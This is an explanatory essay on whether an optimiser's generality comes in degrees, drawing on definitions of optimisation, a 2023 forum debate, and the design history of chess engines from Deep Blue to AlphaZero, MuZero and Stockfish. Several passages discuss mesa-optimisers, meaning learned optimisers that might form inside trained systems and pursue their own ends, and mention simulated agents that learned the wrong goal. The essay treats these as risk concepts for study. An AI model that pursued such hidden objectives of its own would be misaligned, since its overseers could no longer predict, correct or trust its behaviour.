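# Is the generality of an optimiser a matter of degree or all-or-nothing?

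## What is an optimiser, and what is disputed about its generality?

An optimiser is a system that steers outcomes towards a target. A thermostat steers the temperature of a room, a chess program steers the result of a game, and a person steers many things in an ordinary day. Researchers in artificial intelligence also sort optimisers by breadth. A narrow optimiser can optimise in only a few kinds of task, while a general one can optimise in many, including kinds that nobody prepared it for. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, is a common example of a narrow system, and human beings are the usual example of a general one.

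People disagree about whether an optimiser's generality comes in degrees. On the graded notion it does, so a system that can learn three games is somewhat more general than a system that can play one. On the binary notion, general systems differ in kind from all others, and adding more games doesn't bring a system closer to being general. Part of the difficulty is that the word "optimiser" has two senses, and many systems are optimisers in only one of them.

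### Steering and searching

The looser sense is behavioural and concerns only where things end up. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, proposed a way to put a number on it in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). The calculation needs a ranking of the possible outcomes from worst to best, and some way of counting them. Let N be the number of possible outcomes, and n the number that rank at least as high as the one that actually happened. The power of the process, in bits, is then

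log₂(N / n)

A process that reaches the best of 1,024 outcomes has shown 10 bits of optimisation power, while one that reaches the worst outcome in the better half has shown 1 bit. This measure does not depend on how the process reached the outcome.

A single good outcome could be luck, and Alex Flint's definition in *The ground of optimization* (2020) is stricter on this point. It says that an optimising system is a physical process that moves predictably towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a broad range of starting points (the "basin"), and keeps doing so when disturbed on the way. Flint also does not separate the thing that optimises from the thing it works on. A thermostat lying on a workbench optimises nothing, but a thermostat, a heater and a room together form a system that returns to 20 degrees after someone opens a window.

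The stricter sense is structural. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) counts a system as an optimiser only if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on some objective, and only if the system itself represents that objective. This restriction is useful because anyone who knows that a system chooses by scoring options has some idea of how it will fail, for instance where its internal picture of the world is wrong. A record of good behaviour in familiar conditions is much less helpful for predicting failures.

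The thermostat shows the difference between the two senses most clearly. Together with its room and heater, it passes Flint's test. It fails the structural test because it compares a single reading with a single setting and flips a switch, without evaluating any alternatives.

A bottle cap is a more awkward case, which Daniel Filan discusses in *Bottle caps aren't optimisers* (2018). In the summary of Yudkowsky's idea reprinted in *[SEQ RERUN] Measuring Optimization Power*, the power of a process depends on how improbable its goal would be without the process. Water has almost no chance of staying in an upturned bottle without a cap, so the cap gets a high score, which nobody wants to accept. Flint's definition handles the cap better, because spilt water doesn't tend to return to the bottle, so there is no broad basin of attraction. The structural definition excludes the cap outright.

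Chess engines are optimisers on both definitions. A strong engine can win from a wide range of positions against an opponent trying to disrupt its play, and a classical engine does this by searching possible continuations and scoring the resulting positions. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) use the leading chess programs as their example of "narrow AI" that pursues goals without being conscious.

A program can play a game without searching, though. A commenter under *Measuring Optimization Power* pointed to a program that plays provably correct checkers from the standard opening position, and concluded that playing checkers must require no optimisation power, because a machine can now do it as mechanically as water runs downhill. That conclusion looks wrong in the behavioural sense of optimisation, because the perfect player still hits a small target among many possible results. The commenter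 has a point in the structural sense, because a player could read its moves from a finished table, without searching, and never lose a game it could have drawn.

Behavioural definitions also cover many systems that most people find uninteresting. *Defining optimization*, a research note on the problem, observes that almost any such definition will include a simple physical system that settles into a resting state, like a marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl. It adds that whatever a system ends up doing, someone can declare afterwards that this exact result was the target. The note treats this second problem as something a good definition should clear up, not as a serious threat, but it matters for generality. If an observer can name the targets afterwards, every system succeeds at everything, so counting the tasks a system can do is informative only if the domains and the standard of success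 are fixed in advance.

### Power, breadth and origin

Yudkowsky's number applies to one ranking of outcomes at a time. Deep Blue could score very high on the ranking "win this chess game" and score nothing on any other. Breadth is therefore separate from power, although the literature often treats them together. For example, Muehlhauser and Salamon adopt Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and suggest calling it the "optimization power" concept of intelligence. Used this way, the phrase covers both how small a target a system can hit and how many kinds of target it can aim at.

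How optimiser-like a system is and how broad it is are easy to confuse. In the forum thread *What Separates an Optimizer From Something We Merely Describe as Optimizing?*, a reply suggests that things are more optimiser-like the more reliably they converge on a target, whatever the starting conditions and obstacles. The reply contrasts AlphaGo, a Go program that always plays to win, with a base language model, which has learnt to continue text but has had no further training as an assistant. If the opening words change, the base model does something completely different. By this measure, AlphaGo is strongly optimiser-like even though it covers only one game, while the base model is barely optimiser-like despite covering an enormous range of subjects. Someone could therefore accept that being an optimiser comes in degrees and still hold that generality does not.

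An optimiser's origin also matters. Engineers wrote Deep Blue's search by hand, but other systems are produced by biological evolution or by training, which repeatedly adjusts a neural network according to how well it performs. Hubinger and colleagues call the outer process the base optimiser. It may produce a bundle of heuristics, which are rules that give good answers in familiar cases without any searching. It may instead produce a system that itself searches for options that score well on an objective of its own, called a learned optimiser or mesa-optimiser. Humans are the usual example. Natural selection favoured genes that spread, and it produced creatures that make plans about other things, such as careers and holidays. Hubinger and colleagues say explicitly that a trained system need not be an optimiser. Their definition also does not require breadth, so a learned optimiser that could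 do only one thing would still qualify.

When training produces a system, "general" can describe either the training procedure or the trained system. For example, the name AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, refers to both a learning procedure and the players it produces. The procedure takes the rules of a game and trains a network by having it play against itself. It worked for chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, but each trained network plays only one of these games. How general AlphaZero is therefore depends on whether the name refers to the procedure or to a trained player.

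### The exchange of February 2023

The dispute appeared unusually plainly in the comments under *Bing chat is the AI fire alarm*, a February 2023 forum post about Microsoft's new chatbot. A newcomer had argued that a language model only predicts the next word and so could not be dangerous. One commenter, here called the questioner, replied with a list of concepts on which the two might differ, including mesa-optimisers and narrow versus general intelligence, and asked how general the newcomer thought a large language model was. Someone else, here called the respondent, responded to the questions in the newcomer's place.

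The questioner held that generality is a matter of degree, and supported this with a ranking. Deep Blue can only play chess and cannot even do the "easier" job of running a thermostat. AlphaZero is more general because it can learn chess, Go or shogi. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, plays chess worse than AlphaZero, and only if the user writes the game out in standard notation, but it is more general still because human language covers chess and a vast number of other things. On this view, an optimiser is more general if it handles more domains or broader ones, and the categories have fuzzy edges.

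The ranking is intuitive, but it mixes two kinds of item. Deep Blue and GPT-3 are finished systems, whereas AlphaZero ranks between them as a learning procedure. The chess player that AlphaZero produces would tie with Deep Blue, since each plays one game. This doesn't refute the graded notion of generality, because learning procedures could have a ranking of their own. But the questioner's best-known example of an increase in generality, from Deep Blue to AlphaZero, compares a finished system with a learning procedure.

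The respondent also objected that counting domains looks at outward behaviour, when what matters is how a system works inside. The respondent granted that people ultimately care about behaviour, but argued that knowledge of the internals is a better guide to future behaviour than a tally of past successes. AlphaZero contains a lot of machinery specialised for two-player games with discrete positions and moves. Several board games fit that description, but the respondent still considered the algorithm specialised, and would not call it or any other system of the day, including GPT-3, general at all. The respondent compared narrow systems to insects or plants and general ones to complex agents, and denied that a fruit fly's skill at dodging a swatter was even a small portion of general intelligence.

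The respondent then argued that narrow optimisers such as hand-built chess engines are "islands in the design space", written fully formed by people who were already general intelligences. On this view, nobody could reach a chess engine by starting from another kind of program, mutating it repeatedly and keeping whatever scores better. Nor could the same method lead from a classical engine such as Stockfish 8 to AlphaZero, or from AlphaZero to a GPT model. (The respondent counted versions of a design that differ only in size as one design.) Clever people made each jump by having a new idea, as they did with successive kinds of aircraft. The respondent therefore expected optimisers that arise naturally, through training or evolution, to be general and not to resemble chess engines.

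Whether generality comes in degrees was important to the respondent, who feared that a general optimiser might form inside a trained system and pursue its own ends. The respondent put the chance of catastrophe from AI below 1 in 100 if all further progress were certain to come from successive human designs. If optimisers that form inside trained systems are general from the start, researchers also have no small, harmless ones to practise on, which the respondent admitted was bleak.

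The questioner and the respondent never agreed on which examples would count as evidence. The questioner replied that narrow learned optimisers already exist, citing simulated agents that learned the wrong goal in mazes and a simple video game, and the many separate drives that evolution left in humans. The respondent answered that humans are general, so they cannot count against a claim about narrow optimisers, and that the simulated agents were too simple to be optimisers except in the weak sense that a thermostat is one.

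### What there is to test

The respondent's position contains at least three claims, and they do not stand or fall together.

One claim is that generality has a threshold, and that systems above it differ in kind from systems below it. If generality is a matter of degree, there is no such threshold. Anyone defending the threshold claim has to say what a system gains at the threshold that no system below it has to a lesser degree.

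Another claim, that generality is a fact about internal structure, is compatible with generality being a matter of degree. By the respondent's own account, AlphaZero's machinery fits a larger class of problems than a chess program's does, and designs could naturally be ranked by the size of the class they fit. The respondent also conceded that AlphaZero is more general than a classical engine if generality is treated as a matter of degree. Looking inside a system therefore does not by itself reveal a threshold. Conversely, a threshold could exist in behaviour alone, if systems turned out to manage either a handful of tasks or nearly all of them.

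The claim about origins is that narrow optimisers do not arise without a designer. It is the most open to experiment. The respondent said it would be refuted by a learned optimiser that is not general, together with a good argument that it really is an optimiser. However, the respondent called learned optimisers "demons" and made generality part of the word's meaning. The respondent also proposed to recognise them by asking whether a second optimiser with its own objective explains the system better than a single optimiser with an unwanted objective does. If only general systems count as learned optimisers, the claim is true by definition and no experiment can test it. Under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, which requires internal search but does not require generality, the claim could turn out to be false. A trained network that searched ahead in one game and could do nothing else would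 refute it.

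## How do optimisers that learn differ from optimisers built by hand?

The respondent took most of the examples from game engines. Their builders published detailed descriptions, so anyone can check which parts of an engine people wrote and which parts training produced. The line between the two is less sharp than the phrase "hand-built" suggests, and where it falls has surprisingly little to do with how many games an engine can play.

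### Search with a hand-written evaluation

A classical chess engine has two main parts, a search and an evaluation function. The search looks ahead through a branching tree of the engine's possible moves, the opponent's replies, the engine's next moves, and so on. The tree is far too large to follow to the end of the game, so the search stops at some depth and applies the evaluation function, a formula that gives a position a score. The engine then works back up the tree, assuming that it will pick the highest-scoring move at its own turns and that the opponent will pick the lowest-scoring one. This procedure is called minimax. Alpha-beta search reaches the same answer faster by skipping the remaining replies to a move once one reply shows that the move is worse than an alternative already examined.

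Deep Blue's 480 purpose-built chips examined 126 million positions a second on average in the longer searches of the 1997 match (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, *Deep Blue*, 2001). In three minutes the machine could check every line to a depth of about 12 moves, counting both sides' moves, and it followed forcing lines further. Even the hardware was specialised for chess, since the part of the chip that generated moves was an 8-by-8 array of circuits laid out like a chessboard.

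Most of the chess knowledge went into the evaluation function. The chips could recognise about 8,000 patterns, each with its own value, and the score of a position was essentially the sum of these values. Some patterns were as simple as a certain piece on a certain square, while others combined several facts. For example, the value of a rook on a file (a column of the board) depended on whether an enemy pawn stood there, what guarded the far end, how central the file was and how many rooks were involved. A rook blocked by a pawn that could capture an enemy pawn, and so might soon leave the file, got about half the value of a rook on a clear file. Campbell and colleagues considered this rule critical in the second game of the match.

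People supplied nearly all of this. After Kasparov beat an earlier version in 1996, the team spent most of the time before the rematch working on the evaluation function. They added features to fix weaknesses exposed in those games and in practice games against the grandmaster Joel Benjamin. Benjamin and three other grandmasters also compiled an opening book of about 4,000 positions by hand.

Even so, some of Deep Blue came from data. An automatic tuning tool showed that the hand-set values for the pawns sheltering the king were systematically too low, and the team raised them. Statistics from 700,000 grandmaster games also influenced its choice of opening moves. The practice predated Deep Blue. In *Deep Thought's eval tuning program*, a member of the team behind Deep Blue's predecessor recalls writing a program in 1988 that fitted the weights of the evaluation function by least squares,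 a standard statistical method for matching a formula to data as closely as possible.

### Learning the evaluation by self-play

AlphaZero keeps the division between search and evaluation, but it learns the evaluation. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, replaced the hand-written formula with a neural network that takes in a position s and gives two outputs:

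(p, v) = f_θ(s)

Here θ stands for the network's adjustable weights. The output p is a list of probabilities, one for each move, indicating which moves look worth playing. The output v forecasts the result on a scale from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win).

The search is a Monte Carlo tree search, which grows its tree unevenly and spends most of its effort on promising moves. It runs many simulations, 800 per move during training. Each simulation walks down the tree from the current position until it reaches a position that the network has not yet evaluated. The network evaluates it, and the search adds the result to a running average for every move on the path. At each step of the walk, the search picks the move a with the highest total of

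Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) gives this version for AlphaZero's successor MuZero, which searches in nearly the same way. Q is the move's average value so far, P is the probability the network gave it, N(s,a) is the number of visits to that move, and N(s) is the number of visits to all moves from the position. The factor c starts at 1.25 and grows very slowly.

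Suppose the search has made 100 visits from some position. Move A has 60 of them, an average value of 0.5 and a probability of 0.6. Move B has 5 visits, an average of 0.45 and a probability of 0.3. Adding each move's bonus to its average gives about 0.62 for A and 1.08 for B, so the next simulation tries B. B's bonus shrinks as it collects visits, and eventually the moves with the best averages get most of the visits. In a match, AlphaZero plays the move with the most visits.

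Training starts from random weights. The program plays against itself and records, for each position, the share of visits that each move received (π) and the final result of the game (z). It then adjusts the weights to reduce

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises wrong forecasts of the result. The second pulls the network's move probabilities towards those produced by the search, and the third keeps the weights small (its c is a different constant from the one above). Repeating this loop can improve the network because a search of 800 simulations usually selects better moves than the network does alone, which gives the network slightly better moves to learn from.

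AlphaZero's trained chess player played 100 games against Stockfish 8, a leading classical engine, winning 28, drawing 72 and losing none. A separately trained shogi player won 90 of 100 games against Elmo, the champion shogi program, and lost 8. In chess, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million, so it must have chosen them far more selectively. The two sides ran on different kinds of hardware, though, and the score does not isolate how much learning contributed.

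People still supplied several things besides the search and the learning procedure. They programmed in the exact rules, which the search used to work out the position after each move, exclude illegal moves and recognise the end of a game. They arranged the input as a stack of board-sized grids, 119 for chess, which show the pieces over the last eight positions and the state of special rules such as castling. They laid out the output for chess as 4,672 conceivable moves. They also set a maximum game length and used the typical number of legal moves to scale the random noise that makes self-play explore. The design assumes two players who take turns and a single result at the end.

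Silver and colleagues call AlphaZero's algorithm "fully generic", whereas the respondent saw a lot of machinery specialised for two-player board games. Each description is partly right. Apart from the exploration noise, the same search and training settings served all three games, and replacing the careful layout of the moves with a plain list gave almost the same final strength. AlphaZero also stopped using the rotations and reflections that AlphaGo Zero had exploited, because they preserve the value of a position in Go but not in chess. But AlphaZero cannot handle a game with hidden cards, or one that it can see only as pixels.

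### Learning the rules as well

MuZero removed some of these assumptions two years later. Its network has three parts. The first turns what the program observes, such as a board or recent video frames, into an internal state, which is a set of numbers. The second predicts the next internal state and the immediate reward from the current state and an action. The third gives move probabilities and a value, as AlphaZero's network does. The search runs entirely on internal states and doesn't use the rules to work out what follows a move.

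Training doesn't require these internal states to resemble the real board. The program only has to predict the rewards, the values and the search's move choices, which it is trained to do five steps ahead at a time. Inside the search tree, it can consider illegal moves or play on past the end of the game. This does little harm because the network quickly learns not to suggest moves that never occur, and training teaches it to keep predicting the same value once a game is over.

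Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. They also ran it on 57 Atari video games, which have one player, moving images and points awarded during play. Its median score was about 20 times that of human testers, and it beat R2D2, the best earlier learning program, on 42 of them.

The phrase "without any knowledge of the game rules" applies to MuZero's planning, but not to the system around it. A real game engine still enforces the rules in training games and determines the winner, and it supplies the program with the legal moves before each turn. People also chose how many past frames or positions the network receives, and they wrote the search. Even so, the change from AlphaZero to MuZero weakens the respondent's picture of AlphaZero as a specialised machine. DeepMind removed the built-in rules and the restriction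 to two players, kept most of the rest, and got a procedure that works on a much larger class of problems.

The table shows where each part of the three engines came from.

| Part | Deep Blue | AlphaZero | MuZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search procedure | People | People | People |
| What follows from a move, during search | People | People | Training |
| Which moves are legal | People | People | People for the current move, training further ahead |
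| Score of a position | People, with a little automatic tuning | Training | Training |
| Which moves to examine first | People | Training | Training |
| Opening play | People and grandmaster records | Training | Training |
| Form of the input | People | People | People |

### How Stockfish changed its evaluation function

DeepMind built AlphaZero as a new program. Stockfish, an open-source engine that volunteers maintain, went from a hand-written evaluation to a learned one while remaining in use, and its developers measured the changes as they made them.

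Stockfish 8 scored positions much as Deep Blue did. It added up hand-written features such as material, mobility and king safety, each multiplied by a weight. The developers set the weights partly by hand and partly by automatic tuning. A small neural network called an NNUE ("efficiently updatable neural network") later replaced this scoring method. Most of the board stays the same after a move, so the engine recalculates only the parts of the network that the move affects, which an ordinary processor can do quickly enough for an alpha-beta search. The design came from shogi programs. According to the Chess Programming Wiki (2023), Hisayori Noda (known online as Nodchip) brought it to Stockfish in 2019.

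The developers added the network to the main version on 6 August 2020. They had trained it on millions of positions already scored by a search of moderate depth, so it learned to approximate such a search's score without searching. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports the test results in Elo points, on which a lead of 100 corresponds to an expected score of about 64%. In 60,000 fast games against the hand-written evaluation, the network version won 24,193 and lost 8,543, a gain of about 93 points. In 40,000 games with twice the thinking time and eight processor threads, the gain was about 89.

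For a while the engine used both methods. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20200806-1946* records a change from the same evening that restricted the network to positions where the two sides had roughly equal material. In lopsided positions the engine used the old formula, which was faster to compute. *Stockfish NNUE*, an encyclopedia-style history of the project, puts the hybrid's gain at about 20 Elo points. The hybrid became the default later that month, and Stockfish 12 followed on 2 September. The Stockfish team expected it to win at least ten times as many game pairs as it lost against version 11 (in a game pair, the engines play the same opening twice and swap colours).

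The Stockfish team deleted the hand-written evaluation in version 16.1, released in February 2024. That version was up to 27 Elo points stronger than its predecessor, but it also included new networks, so the figure does not measure the effect of the deletion alone.

Since about 2013, the project has accepted few changes to its play without a match test, which volunteers run on donated computers through a system called Fishtest. The test compares two hypotheses, for example that a change is worth 1.75 Elo points and that it is worth only 0.25. As the games come in, Fishtest calculates the probability of the results under each hypothesis and takes the natural logarithm of the first divided by the second. The change passes if this number reaches 2.94 and fails if it falls to −2.94. The threshold is the natural logarithm of 0.95/0.05, which keeps the chances of wrongly passing and wrongly failing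 a change at about 5% each. A forum thread, *Stockfish NNUE (Sergio 1817) vs Stockfish 060820 (Sergio 1817) (32 Thread Test)*, includes the record of one change from August 2020 that passed after 3,200 games, with 287 wins, 183 losses and 2,730 draws.

### Was there a path on from the classical engine?

Stockfish's history counts against part of the respondent's claim that repeated mutation and selection could not turn Stockfish 8 into AlphaZero. Stockfish went from a hand-written evaluation to an entirely learned one through a series of working engines, each stronger than the last, including a hybrid of the two that played well.

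Silver and colleagues list several earlier engines that fell between the two designs, learning part of their evaluation but keeping an alpha-beta search. Meep used hand-written features but learned all the weights by playing itself, and it beat international masters in 13 out of 15 games. Giraffe used a neural network whose inputs included hand-designed maps of which pieces attacked which squares, and it reached about the level of an international master. Classical and learned engines look like separate inventions mainly because the famous examples are at the extremes.

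This history does not refute what the respondent said about mutation. Fishtest keeps the changes that win, but people choose which changes to try, and they usually have a reason to expect them to work. The network's design came from another game more or less finished. A report, *The 19th Top Chess Engine Championship, TCEC19*, described its possible arrival in Stockfish as a "radical change to the architecture". People also still design parts of the evaluation. In January 2026 the Stockfish team gave version 18's network extra inputs that mark which pieces are under threat, and reported a gain of up to 46 Elo points over version 17. In version 19, later the same year, the team removed some of those inputs as redundant and added others for pairs of pawns.

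There is also some evidence of a real gap around AlphaZero. According to Silver and colleagues, chess programs that used a traditional Monte Carlo search in 2017 were much weaker than alpha-beta programs, and alpha-beta programs with neural networks could not compete with those that used faster hand-written evaluations. Either change alone would have made a top engine worse, yet AlphaZero combined both and beat a top engine. They suggest that this is because neural networks make occasional large errors. Minimax passes the largest of these up the tree, while Monte Carlo search averages over many positions, so the errors tend to cancel. If this is right, a developer in 2017 who accepted only immediate improvements would have rejected both changes that led to AlphaZero. The gap on the evaluation side closed three years later, when a network became fast enough for alpha-beta search.

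Stockfish also never became a system like AlphaZero. It still runs an alpha-beta search that people wrote and refine, and it still plays only chess and close variants. Its history shows that there is a gradual path from a hand-written evaluation to a learned one, but not that a blind process would find that path or that the path leads towards generality.

### Learning and breadth are separate

Hand-built programs can be broad. Since 2005, researchers in general game playing have held competitions in which a program receives the rules of an unfamiliar game in a formal language, gets a few minutes to prepare, and then plays. CadiaPlayer, which Hilmar Finnsson and Yngvi Björnsson built at Reykjavik University, won the main competition in 2007, 2008 and 2012. It simulated many games from the current position, using largely random moves, and favoured the moves that led to good results more often.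 It gathered statistics during play but needed no training beforehand. Finnsson and Björnsson had written no evaluation function for any particular game, so it could play any game that the language could express, which at the time meant finite games without chance or hidden information.

For each new game, someone has to set up AlphaZero's input and output and then train a network from scratch. Training took 9 hours for chess, 12 for shogi and 34 for Go, with 5,000 of Google's specialised chips generating the games. The finished chess network cannot play Go, because its input is the wrong shape for a Go position and its outputs are chess moves.

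*Reimagining Chess with AlphaZero* describes nine variants of chess, including one without castling and one in which pawns can move sideways. Although these were small changes to a single game, the researchers chose to train a new network from random weights for each variant. They wanted expert play under the new rules, and the ordinary chess network had been fitted to the old ones. They did not test how well that network would have played the variants. It might have played passably in the milder ones, since AlphaZero's search is given the new rules directly.

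General game players gave up strength for breadth, and none came close to the best specialised engines at chess or Go. The textbook *Learning to Play* credits AlphaZero with first showing that a program can be both general and strong. This is true of AlphaZero's learning procedure, but each trained player handles only one game. CadiaPlayer was a single finished program that could play many games, though comparatively weakly. Stockfish has a learned evaluation but is almost as narrow as Deep Blue was, since it plays only chess and a few variants. Learning is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for breadth.

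### What AlphaGo Zero was evidence for

In 2017, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson disagreed about what the success of AlphaGo Zero, a simple learning program, implied for AI in general. The program used no hand-written features and no human games, and after three days of self-play it was superhuman at Go. The disagreement continued their 2008 argument about "foom", Yudkowsky's word for a single AI project rapidly improving its own system until it is far ahead of everyone else. Hanson expected progress to be spread across many firms and to depend on many separate improvements.

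In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded, Yudkowsky took this as evidence for his side of the debate with Hanson. He had said earlier in that debate that "our accumulated skills are crap", and a program that surpassed centuries of Go expertise without using it seemed to support him. He also argued that on Hanson's view a single laboratory should not pull far ahead, because adapting AI to a new domain should take many components from a whole market of developers. AlphaGo Zero was much simpler than that. If others could not copy it, he thought, the reason was Google's specialised chips, DeepMind's skill at using ideas that were already public, or both. He also stressed how quickly the program improved. However, AlphaGo Zero did not redesign its own learning procedure, so its speed is not an example of the self-improvement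 that he had mostly argued about in 2008.

Hanson replied that the best evidence of how complex a strong and broad system has to be is the complexity of actual strong and broad systems, of which the human brain is arguably one. He suggested that, until there are artificial ones, people could look at how complex the whole range of the strongest and broadest available systems tends to be. One capable system that relies mainly on one simple tool is weak evidence either way. He had made a related point about the original AlphaGo in *How Different AGI Software*, where he accepted that a single innovation sometimes makes a big difference but held that most value comes from many small ones.

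Much of the disagreement is about whether Go resembles the tasks that matter. Go suits self-play because it has exact rules, a clear winner and unlimited practice, and few jobs are like that. AlphaZero's results in chess and shogi, published less than two months later, gave Yudkowsky's view a little support, because the method needed almost no adjustment for games in which programmers had spent decades refining specialised engines. The results did not answer Hanson's objection, since success at three board games is still far from a broad system.

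Stockfish's later development partly supports each of them. The engine regained its lead through many small improvements, using a network design from shogi and training data from other projects. The Stockfish team called the freedom to combine those datasets essential to the progress in version 14. This is close to the shared, piecemeal innovation that Hanson described. But much of that data came from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero. For version 19, the Stockfish team used a Leela network to rescore hundreds of billions of training positions. The hand-engineered search therefore now relies on scores that come largely from a program that learned chess by playing itself.

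## Is there a threshold past which an optimiser is fully general?

All game-playing programs are limited in the problems they can handle, from Deep Blue, which plays a single game, to MuZero, whose learning procedure can master many. On the binary notion of generality, there is a point past which an optimiser no longer has such limits. Thane Ruthenis (2023) argues for this notion in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, using a well-understood precedent from computer science.

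### The argument from universality

The precedent for such a threshold is Turing-completeness, also called universality. In 1936 Alan Turing described imaginary machines that read and write symbols on an endless tape by following a fixed table of rules. He showed that some of these machines can imitate all the others, if the tape starts with the right program on it. A system is universal if it can carry out any computation in this way, given enough time and memory. A laptop can run any program that a supercomputer can, only more slowly. A pocket calculator can't, and adding function keys doesn't bring it any closer to being universal. So at least one important ability is all-or-nothing.

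Ruthenis claims that human intelligence is fully general because people can reason about any mathematical object and can handle complicated systems by grouping the parts into larger units. For example, they group chess moves into a strategy, or traders into a market. These larger units follow their own rules, which people can also learn. If mathematics can describe everything in the world, then people can understand any system and solve problems in any environment. Some systems are too complicated to hold in the head, but Ruthenis treats this as a quantitative limit that pen and paper can ease.

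The essay also argues that any general system would have to be general in the same way. An agent is always smaller than the world it lives in, so it needs compressed descriptions of it, and it can't know in advance what form the useful ones will take. For example, the rules of chemistry are no guide to those of geopolitics. Ruthenis compares this with probability theory, where a few reasonable requirements leave only one correct way to reason under uncertainty. The essay concludes that a system either is an artificial general intelligence (AGI) "or it isn't, with nothing in-between".

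This last step is the weakest. Insects also live in a world much larger than their brains, and they manage with fixed methods that suit a small part of it. The comparison with probability theory doesn't establish a threshold either, because even if there is only one correct way to reason, people and programs can follow it more or less closely.

Ruthenis adds the caveat that a general core may start out weak. It may get little of the system's computing power or run only occasionally, or instincts may override it most of the time. Modern humans lived as hunter-gatherers for thousands of years before they built civilisations, although their brains had already reached modern size. In that case, the jump in abilities would come some time after the internal change.

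The caveat makes the theory more plausible but much harder to test. A system with a weak general core would behave almost exactly like a system with none, and Ruthenis accepts that observers may not be able to tell them apart by their behaviour. Smooth growth in abilities would therefore not rule out a threshold. Testing the claim would require looking inside the system, and nobody has yet described the core precisely enough to say what to look for.

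### Perfect generality and sharp jumps

One objection to the binary notion is that no mind is perfectly general. Suppose someone picks a long random string, scrambles it with a function that is practically impossible to reverse, and publishes the result. A tiny program that has the original string stored can identify it, but no other mind of any realistic size could, however clever it was. Every system therefore has problems it can't solve, and one could conclude that there is only a continuum of systems that solve more and more problems.

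Some people who expect a sharp jump accept the gaps in human ability but reject the conclusion. Humans can't reverse the scrambling function, but they can learn far more kinds of thing than chimpanzees can, with brains only about three times as large. Beavers build dams and bees build hives by instinct, whereas people learned to build dams and space probes without an instinct for either. A scale of generality can have a large gap in it, and some small set of mental abilities may have carried humans across.

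This is a good answer to the objection, but it only shows that a jump is possible. It also describes human intelligence as much more widely applicable than a chimpanzee's, which is a comparison of degree. A large gap between two species is compatible with generality being a matter of degree if intermediate systems could exist but happen not to be alive. Critics of Ruthenis also offer a different explanation, that language and culture let people accumulate knowledge over many generations while the underlying way of learning stayed much the same.

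### What universality leaves out

The usual reply to the universality argument is that universality is very easy to achieve. The *‘computability’ directory*, a reading list on the theory of computation, includes a 2026 paper that builds a universal machine out of the automation rules in Jira, a task-tracking program for offices, and a 2025 paper on computing with billiard balls. It also lists work on the Turing-completeness of prompting (steering a language model through its input). Nobody thinks that Jira is a general intelligence. If universality were the threshold, many systems would have crossed it long ago without anything dramatic happening.

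Ruthenis acknowledged in the essay that the bar is low, and said in later discussion that universality is only a prerequisite. A general system must also be able to plan with any new model as soon as it builds it. Suppose you forgot everything about noughts and crosses, and someone then told you the rules and gave you an hour to think. You would notice, for example, that the centre square is valuable, and you would easily beat an opponent who moved at random. On this view, animals learn what to do with a new thing mainly by trying it out, whereas people can work it out from a description alone.

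This is a more interesting candidate for the threshold, but Turing-completeness no longer gives it much support. A prerequisite can be all-or-nothing while the ability that depends on it comes in degrees, just as a car's engine is either running or not but the car can go at many speeds. Planning from a description does seem to vary in breadth, since CadiaPlayer could do it only for a limited class of games. Ruthenis could answer that CadiaPlayer relied on simulated games and did not analyse the rules as a person would. But then the difference would be in how efficiently a system uses a description, which also sounds like a matter of degree.

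The definition of universality also leaves out limits on time and memory. Turing's machine has an endless tape, but brains and computers have finite memory, so strictly speaking they aren't universal. A person working without paper can reliably follow a program for only a few dozen steps. Such limits can matter even though they are quantitative, since most differences between a useful mind and a useless one could be quantitative too.

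A further reply accepts that universality is a real threshold and asks what happens on either side of it. The quantities that carry a system across may change smoothly, such as the number and breadth of the heuristics it has learned. One critic illustrated this with the sum

a + ar + ar² + ar³ + … = a / (1 − r)

The sum is 2a when r is 0.5, 5a when r is 0.8 and 10a when r is 0.9. At r = 1 it becomes infinite. The sum is either finite or infinite, but r can rise steadily, and anyone watching the sum would see it grow well before the threshold.

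Ruthenis replied that crossing the threshold would start a new feedback loop, because a system that can build and use its own concepts can use them to build more without waiting for experience. The critics answered that feedback loops already exist, such as AI that helps researchers build better AI, and that Ruthenis had given no reason for the new one to be much stronger. The critics seem right about the theoretical argument, but experiments are needed to determine whether training produces sudden changes.

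### No free lunch

Another argument concerns whether a fully general optimiser could exist at all. In 1997, David Wolpert and William Macready proved the no-free-lunch theorem, which applies to searches that evaluate points one at a time and never repeat a point. If every possible assignment of values to points is equally likely, all such searches do equally well on average. A search that climbs towards higher values does no better than one that moves away from them or one that picks points at random.

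To see why, suppose there are three points, each with the value 0 or 1, and the aim is to find a 1 within two looks. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible functions, or ways to assign the values. The table compares a search that looks at the first point and then the third with one that looks at the first and then the second.

| Values at the three points | First, then third | First, then second |
|---|---|---|
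| 0, 0, 0 | fails | fails |
| 0, 0, 1 | succeeds | fails |
| 0, 1, 0 | fails | succeeds |
| 0, 1, 1 | succeeds | succeeds |
| 1, 0, 0 | succeeds | succeeds |
| 1, 0, 1 | succeeds | succeeds |
| 1, 1, 0 | succeeds | succeeds |
| 1, 1, 1 | succeeds | succeeds |

Both succeed on six of the eight functions, and so does every other search. Whichever point a search tries first, it finds a 1 there for four of the functions. For the other four, the value it has seen gives no information about the remaining points, so the second look finds a 1 for two of those four functions.

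Now suppose the searcher knows that the first and third points are never both 0. This rules out the functions 0, 0, 0 and 0, 1, 0. Looking at the first point and then the third succeeds on all six remaining functions, while looking at the first and then the second succeeds on only five, because it still fails on 0, 0, 1. Looking at the third point works better than looking at the second because it fits what the searcher knows about the function.

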